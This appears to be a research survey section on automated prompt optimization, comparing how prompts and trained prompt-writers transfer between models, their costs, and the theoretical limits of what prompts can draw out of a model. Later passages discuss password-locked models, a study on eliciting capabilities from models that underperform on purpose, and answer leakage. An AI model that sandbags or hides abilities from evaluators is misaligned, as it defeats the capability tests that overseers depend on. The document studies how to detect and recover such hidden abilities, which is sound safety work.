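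Format may explain some of the failures. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* reports that instructions about meaning transfer reliably between models, while rules for structured output and provider-specific formatting need adapting. A prompt-writer that earned its reward mostly by correcting the format of the evaluator's output would therefore write prompts that transfer less well.

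*PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training-free way to reduce "model drifting", the loss of performance when prompts are moved to a new model. The method first searches for good prompts for both the old and the new model on a few calibration tasks. It then uses the resulting pairs to derive a mapping from one model's style to the other's, and applies it to prompts for new tasks. The paper reports consistent improvements in accuracy. The method could also translate a trained writer's prompts, although it needs some searching on the new model first.

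Testing several prompts on a small model and using the best one on a larger model takes less compute. *S2LPP* (Cheng, Li and colleagues) found that models of different sizes tend to prefer the same prompts for question answering and language inference, which would support training a prompt-writer with a small evaluator. But the chess results show that this agreement can't be assumed, so the chosen prompt is worth checking on the larger model before use.

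### Moving the writer to another evaluator

A writer that reads the evaluator's attempts can also write a new prompt for each new evaluator. Singhal and colleagues tested this with the RLPE writer that had trained on Enigmata and gpt-oss-20b. For each new evaluator, the writer read records of that evaluator's attempts and wrote ten prompts.

| New evaluator | Average change from the baseline prompt |
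|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | +12.3 points |
| GPT-5 nano | +1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | −2.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | −3.4 |

The large gain on gpt-oss-120b is close to the 16.8-point gain on the evaluator used in training, even though gpt-oss-120b is six times as large. Outside the gpt-oss family, the writer lowered performance on average. It seems to have learned what works for gpt-oss models more than how to respond to any model's mistakes.

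Another possible explanation is that some of the other evaluators may gain little from prompts on these puzzles. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, already had a budget of 32,000 tokens for reasoning, so a prompt that encourages more reasoning is likely to help it less. Singhal and colleagues don't report how GEPA, a frontier model or the untrained writer would have done with these evaluators, a comparison that would distinguish between the two explanations. Training with several evaluators at once might also help, but they have not tried it.

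GPS transferred better on DeepMath when Batorski and Swoboda used larger evaluators, as long as they had trained the writer with a safeguard against leaked answers. Those evaluators all came from the same family, so this agrees with RLPE's result on gpt-oss-120b. Moving either the prompt or the writer to another family calls for a new test against the baseline prompt.

### What each new task costs

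The JustLogic experiment allows a rough comparison of the options for a new task:

| Option | Labelled examples | Evaluator answers before use | JustLogic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse an RLPE writer | 10 | 10 | 53.0–54.4% |
| Ask GPT-5.6 Sol for a prompt | 10 | 10 | 59.6% |
| Run GEPA | Up to 5,390 | Probably thousands | 65.5% |
| Train a new RLPE writer | About 1,000, plus validation data | Up to 128,000 | Not tested |

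GEPA averaged 3,936 rollouts per search in the experiments of Agrawal and colleagues, so training one RLPE writer takes about as many evaluator answers as 33 searches. Searches can also be much smaller. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* introduces BudgetAPO, a search method for small budgets. Over budgets of 100 to 400 calls, BudgetAPO averaged 65.9% and GEPA averaged 61.0%. At 250 calls per search, training one writer would take about as many calls as 500 searches.

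The gap is smaller in dollar terms. Lesort and colleagues spent about $800 on 141 searches and 24 baseline tests, roughly $5 each. The six GEPA searches with GPT-4.1 mini cost about $14 each. An RLPE run uses five B200 chips for 9 to 14 hours, which would cost $225 to $350 at an assumed price of $5 per chip-hour. These figures leave out staff time and labelling, and a search with an expensive evaluator would cost more.

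A few hundred dollars hardly matters for a task with a lot of traffic. On Enigmata, RLPE's prompts were 6.8 points more accurate than those from GPT-5.6 Sol, which would mean 68,000 more correct answers in a million questions. Both methods produce a fixed prompt, so neither needs the writer once the prompt is in use. Training makes most sense for a stable, high-traffic task with answers a program can check, about a thousand labelled questions and an evaluator that is cheap to run. The evidence is strongest for logic puzzles and other multi-step reasoning.

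Search is the better choice when tasks or evaluators change often, because each change can require a new training run. It also suits a closed evaluator that charges for every call. Reusing a trained writer would avoid both the retraining and the charges, but on JustLogic a single request to a frontier model produced better prompts than the reused writer did from the same ten examples. That request is a sensible first step on any new task, followed by a search if there are enough labelled questions to compare prompts. Training is worth trying if the search no longer finds better prompts and a few more points of accuracy are worth the work.

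Without labelled data, neither training nor an ordinary search can score its prompts. A user could still try GPS or ask a frontier model to write a prompt, but could not measure whether the new prompt was better than the old one. Labelling a few hundred test examples is therefore a better use of effort than choosing between methods.

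## What prompts alone cannot draw out of a model

A search for prompts can stall while the evaluator still gets most questions wrong. A low score under the best prompt found has three possible explanations:

1. The evaluator lacks the ability.
2. The evaluator has the ability, but no prompt brings it out.
3. Some prompt would bring it out, but the search missed it.

The GPS question about the longest geometric progression looks like a clear case of a missing ability. The answer is six terms, from 128 to 972, each 1.5 times the one before. Given the same prompt, the 72-billion-parameter evaluator got it right and the 7-billion-parameter one didn't. Batorski and Swoboda conclude that the smaller model couldn't reason well enough.

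The claim may be right, but the test doesn't establish it. The prompt ended with the base prompt, which allows only an integer, "Yes" or "No" as output, so the small model probably had to answer without trying any ratios. On GSM8K, the same model did far better when it could reason before answering, so a prompt that asked for the steps might have worked. The larger model's success with the same prompt shows only that the prompt was usable.

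### Having an ability and showing it

Some prompt will always get the right answer out of the small model, because a prompt can state the answer. A useful definition of capability has to exclude such prompts. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024), a model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across representative inputs. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, one that doesn't effectively supply the capability. For translating single French words, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator but couldn't include a French–English dictionary.

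It isn't always clear whether a prompt draws out the model's ability or does part of the task for it. The hint "Try ratios such as 3/2 and 4/3" leaves the arithmetic to the model but removes most of the search. Answer leakage is the extreme case, where the prompt gives away the answer and the score reflects the prompt-writer's ability.

Let $\varphi$ be the evaluator's weights, $\hat p$ the best prompt found, and $J_\varphi(p)$ the evaluator's expected score under prompt $p$. If $p$ ranges over reasonable prompts, and $\varphi'$ over $\varphi$ itself and all the weights that a limited amount of fine-tuning could produce, then

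$$J_\varphi(\hat p) \;\le\; \max_{p} J_\varphi(p) \;\le\; \max_{\varphi',\,p} J_{\varphi'}(p).$$

Apart from sampling error, testing a model with prompts measures the left-hand term, which is a lower bound on the other two. A better prompt search can close the gap between the left and middle terms, but closing the gap between the middle and right terms requires changing the model's weights. That change can bring out an ability the model already had or teach it a new one.

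### Why a failed search proves little

Scores often differ so much between prompts that a low score is suspect. In the PlanBench comparison, gpt-oss-20b solved about eleven times as many problems with prompts from Claude Opus 5 as with the baseline prompt. A tester who had tried only the baseline could have concluded that the model was almost unable to plan. Some of the gain, however, may come from planning methods that the better prompts supplied. Automated searches also miss good prompts. On chess puzzles, a prompt found for another model worked better on DeepSeek V4 Pro than any prompt from six searches run on DeepSeek itself.

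*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that deciding whether a working text prompt exists for a given transformer and task is NP-complete, even when the task has a single question and answer. Testing a proposed prompt is easy, but nobody knows an efficient method that finds a working prompt, or rules one out, in every case, and there probably isn't one. The proof assumes that the prompt's length grows at most polynomially with the length of the answers. It also relies on transformers built so that finding a prompt solves a hard logic puzzle, so it doesn't show that the search is hard for an ordinary language model and task.

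Even a score of zero is only limited evidence that an evaluator cannot answer a question. If it fails in 128 independent attempts with the same prompt, its success rate with that prompt could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Labiad and colleagues' larger model solved 19% of the problems it had failed 128 times when given another 128 attempts without hints.

### What a prompt can change inside a fixed network

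Some tasks may be out of reach for any prompt. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, looked for such limits in attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text. Each position $i$ takes a weighted average of information from the positions it can read. The weight it gives to position $j$ is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_r e^{z_{ir}}},$$

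where $z_{ij}$ measures how well the two positions match. Now put one extra token, numbered 0, in front of the text. It adds a term $e^{z_{i0}}$ to the denominator and leaves every other term as it was. If the new token receives a share $\alpha_i$ of the attention, the other weights become

$$A'_{ij} = (1-\alpha_i)\,A_{ij}.$$

Suppose a position gives 40% of its attention to "slow" in a film review and 20% to "sorry". A prefix that takes half of the attention leaves them with 20% and 10%, so "slow" still gets twice as much. The layer's output $t_i$ becomes

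$$t'_i = \alpha_i\,v + (1-\alpha_i)\,t_i,$$

where the vector $v$ depends only on the prefix. The prefix can therefore push the output towards a fixed direction, but it can't change which words in the review matter more than others. Fine-tuning can, because it changes the weights that determine $z_{ij}$.

The result is exact for a single attention layer whose other inputs stay the same, such as the first layer of a model. It applies to instructions placed before the input, not after it. In later layers, the prefix has already altered the representations of the input words, so attention between them can change. Petrov and colleagues show that these changes are nonetheless more restricted than those fine-tuning can make.

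Researchers tested the limits of prompting on small transformers with *prefix-tuning*, which adds trainable vectors in front of the input at every layer. Prefix-tuning can do everything a text prompt of the same length can do and more, so if it fails at a task, a text prompt of that length should fail too.

| What the model had learned | New target | Accuracy with a tuned prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting numbers in ascending order | Sorting in descending order | 0% |
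| Four tasks, with no sign of which one to do | Any one of the four | 90–98% |
| The same four tasks, in a 40-layer model | Sorting, then adding one to each number | 93% |
| The same four tasks, in a 40-layer model | Counting how often each number occurs | 1% |

Full fine-tuning reached 85% on descending order, so the small model could learn the task. The counting task isn't inherently hard either, since a transformer needs only two layers with two attention heads each to solve it. In these experiments, a prefix could select a skill or combine two skills, but it couldn't teach the model a new one.

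*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs a dataset of two examples that share a token and proves that, under some assumptions about the weights, prompt tuning can't make a single-layer transformer with fixed weights fit both. Fine-tuning doesn't have this limitation.

The role of attention in larger models is less settled. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefix-tuning can change attention patterns in language models substantially, especially when the prefix is long compared with the input, but still performs badly. It concludes that fixed attention isn't the reason. This makes the formula above a weaker explanation of why prompts fail in practice, though it doesn't contradict the formula, which covers relative attention within one layer.

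A large language model also has far more skills to combine than a model trained on four number tasks. It can write out intermediate steps and read them back, which the sorting models could not do. The experiments therefore show that some abilities can be beyond the reach of prompts, but they don't show how to recognise those abilities in a modern evaluator.

### A prompt as evidence about the task

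Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, reach a similar limit without considering attention at all. They treat a trained model as an ideal predictor that has seen many tasks and uses the text so far to infer which one it is facing. Let $\tau$ be a possible task, $s$ the prompt and $x_{<n}$ the text after it. The prediction for the next token is

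$$P(x_n \mid s, x_{<n}) = \int P(x_n \mid x_{<n}, \tau)\; P(\tau \mid s, x_{<n})\; d\tau.$$

The prompt affects only the last factor, the probability the predictor assigns to each task. It doesn't change what the predictor would do if the task were known. A task with zero probability after training keeps zero probability under any prompt.

If the target is a single task from the training distribution, some sufficiently long text prompt gives near-optimal predictions. This guarantee assumes enough training data, a large enough network and training that has fully converged. It doesn't cover tasks that require behaviour unlike anything in training, or mixtures of tasks, even if the model knows each task in the mixture.

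Genewein and colleagues trained small networks on flips from coins whose probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, the ideal prediction for heads on this training data is $(h+1)/(n+2)$, which is $7/12$, or 58%, after six heads and four tails. The target was a mixture in which each sequence came from one of two coins, with heads probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. For that mixture, the same ten flips make the 0.8 coin 16 times as likely as the other, so the best prediction for heads is 76%. A prompt of extra flips can make the original predictor more confident in one region of probabilities, but can't make it rule out every probability except 0.2 and 0.8.

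The experimental results were consistent with this. No prefix of six tokens or vectors reached the best possible performance on the mixture, and increasing the length to 25 didn't help. Full fine-tuning did reach it, as did LoRA on the transformer. For a single coin with a heads probability of 0.2, six tuned vectors reached the best possible performance, but no sequence of six actual flips did. So when a search over text fails, tuning vectors (soft prompting) may still work.

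A good score with a tuned soft prompt does not prove that the model learned the ability in training. Genewein and colleagues tuned a soft prompt for a transformer with random, untrained weights, and the transformer then predicted flips from random coins almost optimally, at least up to the sequence length used in tuning.

The theory is hard to apply to current language models because nobody can list the tasks in their training data, and Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that "substantially novel" is difficult to define at that scale. A per-sample prompt-writer might also avoid the problem with mixtures when the input reveals which task applies, whereas in the coin example only the flips reveal this.

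### What the length of a prompt rules out

There are also too few short prompts to produce every longer output. If the evaluator always picks its most likely next token, each prompt leads to one output for a given input. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are $32{,}000^{10}$ prompts of ten tokens but $32{,}000^{20}$ outputs of twenty, so ten-token prompts can't produce most of those outputs. When Petrov and colleagues prompted LLaMA-7B with each of its 32,000 tokens in turn, it produced only 24,426 different completions. By changing a single input vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token completions without searching exhaustively.

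Yu and colleagues prove two further limits for a fixed transformer:

- If an answer is long enough and the prompt is much shorter, the prompt barely changes the average log probability of the answer's tokens. Its influence fades as the output grows.
- If a prompt is far longer than the question and answer, the transformer tends towards the same answer for every question with the same length and the same last token.

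The lengths at which these effects begin depend on the transformer, and the proofs don't give them for any real model. The theorem about short prompts also concerns one exact reference text. A maths evaluator can reach the right number through many solutions, and a short instruction can change which one it starts to write. The theorem is therefore consistent with OPRO's result, where a one-line instruction raised accuracy on GSM8K by more than eight points over the standard phrase.

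### Password-locked models

Testers can't determine from theory whether a particular model has an ability they have missed. To study that situation, Greenblatt and colleagues made models with known hidden abilities. Each model performed well when a password was in the prompt and otherwise imitated a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the ability without the password. The score with the password showed how much there was to recover.

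The four main tasks were writing code, solving competition maths, explaining bugs in code and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. On the three tasks with longer answers, fine-tuning on a single high-quality demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations. This may be partly because a choice between four options carries at most two bits of information, while a worked solution shows the model much more about what the tester wants.

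Fine-tuning on demonstrations from one category of maths problem restored performance on the others. Training on one domain could also recover abilities locked with a different password, although on MMLU the results varied between subjects.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama but often well below their own hidden level, however many demonstrations they received. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's evaluation of its own Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model to elicit dangerous capabilities. Even good demonstrations didn't fully recover the ability to explain bugs, probably because the hidden behaviour came from reinforcement learning, which worked better on this task than fine-tuning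 on the reference explanations.

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, only a way to score answers, but it was less reliable than training on demonstrations. In one method, expert iteration, the locked model attempted 640 problems in each of 50 rounds and trained on the 64 best attempts from each round. This recovered most of the ability on code and bug explanations when the model's visible performance was good enough to start from. It worked less well on maths when the visible behaviour imitated a very weak model that almost never found a correct solution.

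If the locked model solves one problem in 1,000, a round of 640 attempts contains 0.64 correct solutions on average, so nearly all of the 64 attempts the program keeps are wrong. A prompt-writer can similarly get stuck when none of its prompts leads to a correct answer.

These experiments compare fine-tuning methods and don't test how well prompts would work. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to protect the locks against jailbreaks, and consider the models poorly suited to evaluating prompt-based methods. The locked abilities may also have been unusually easy to recover, because most of the models had received extra training on the task before or during locking. In a toy task, small models locked from the start of their training needed two to four times as much data to unlock. An ability that a model doesn't show for some other reason could be even harder to recover.

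### Recovering an ability or teaching one

A higher score after fine-tuning is also hard to interpret, because the model may have learned something new. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) note in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a model that lacks an ability and one in which it is latent can start from the same score, and both can improve with more data. They propose measuring how much the model had to learn from the training examples.

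Suppose training goes through $n$ examples one at a time. Let $\ell_i$ be the model's loss on the label of example $i$ just before it trains on that example, measured in bits, and let $L_{\text{test}}$ be the final model's average loss on new examples. The excess description length is

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\right).$$

Suppose a model labels film reviews at chance before training, with a loss of 1 bit per label, and ends training at 0.2 bits. If the loss drops to 0.2 after five examples, the EDL is $5 \times 0.8 = 4$ bits. If it falls steadily over 1,000 examples, the EDL is about 400 bits. The sudden drop suggests that the model could already judge reviews and only had to learn what the labels meant, while the steady fall looks more like the model learning to judge reviews during training.

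However, a model can also learn something from a few bits. Donoway and colleagues use toy models to show that a single example can reveal much about an underlying rule, and that learning the answer format alone causes rapid early improvement. On SUBJ, a few examples might reveal a labelling convention that the evaluator didn't know. Testing on other skills that don't share that convention or format would help separate these cases.

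Experiments with language models support the broad distinction. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits in a single example can be enough for a model to reach much of its maximum performance when the training elicits existing knowledge. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between pretrained and fine-tuned models. So few parameters have little room to store a complex new skill, so elicitation is the more likely explanation. Half is the best case, though, and some of the gain could come from learning the output format.

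### Matching the test to the question

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two approaches that evaluators commonly choose between. They can prompt a "helpful-only" model, which is trained without the usual refusals, and often add *scaffolding*, software that lets the model use tools or work in several steps. Or they can fine-tune the model for the capability they want to measure. Prompting is more convenient because they can use the same model for many tests.

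Fine-tuning remains a standard comparison in research on hidden abilities. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), a study of models that underperform on purpose, describes supervised fine-tuning as the most widely adopted method and a strong one, able to recover hidden capability from a few correct demonstrations. The study also tests *prefilling*, where the tester writes the beginning of the model's answer, and prompts with five worked examples. Its own method changes the activity of selected attention heads, which, like fine-tuning, requires access to the model's internals.

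There is a good case for testing with prompts alone. Most people who use a model through a company's interface can't change its weights, so the test covers what they could achieve. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) compares prompting to behavioural science because researchers use it to study a model through language, its normal interface. The paper also points out that prompting first revealed abilities such as learning from examples in the prompt and reasoning step by step. A high score is also easier to interpret when nobody has changed the weights, as long as the prompt doesn't leak the answer.

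But a low score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Users will collectively try many more prompts than a tester, and one of them may find a prompt that the search missed. If the weights are public, anyone with a few good demonstrations can also fine-tune the model. Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately exclude this kind of fine-tuning from their definition of possessing a capability, so a model could lack a capability by their definition and still gain it after a little training. Testing with fine-tuning has limits too, because it doesn't measure what tools or scaffolding would add and can fail when the demonstrations are poor. Genewein and colleagues also cite comparisons in which models generalised worse from fine-tuning than from the same kind of information in the prompt.

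The choice therefore depends on what the score is for. Someone choosing a prompt for a product needs the score under that prompt, since the product can't use an ability that no usable prompt draws out. Someone testing whether a model could do something dangerous should combine prompts from several sources, repeated attempts, the tools that users would have and, where the weights are available, fine-tuning on demonstrations from the strongest source.

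A trained prompt-writer can raise the lower bound in such a test, but its failure is informative only if it usually finds good prompts when they exist. A tester can check this on tasks with a known prompt that greatly improves the evaluator's score. The prompt-writer starts from an ordinary base prompt, without seeing the known one, and has the same budget as in the real test. If it often scores far below the known prompt, its low scores on other tasks are more likely to reflect a failed search.
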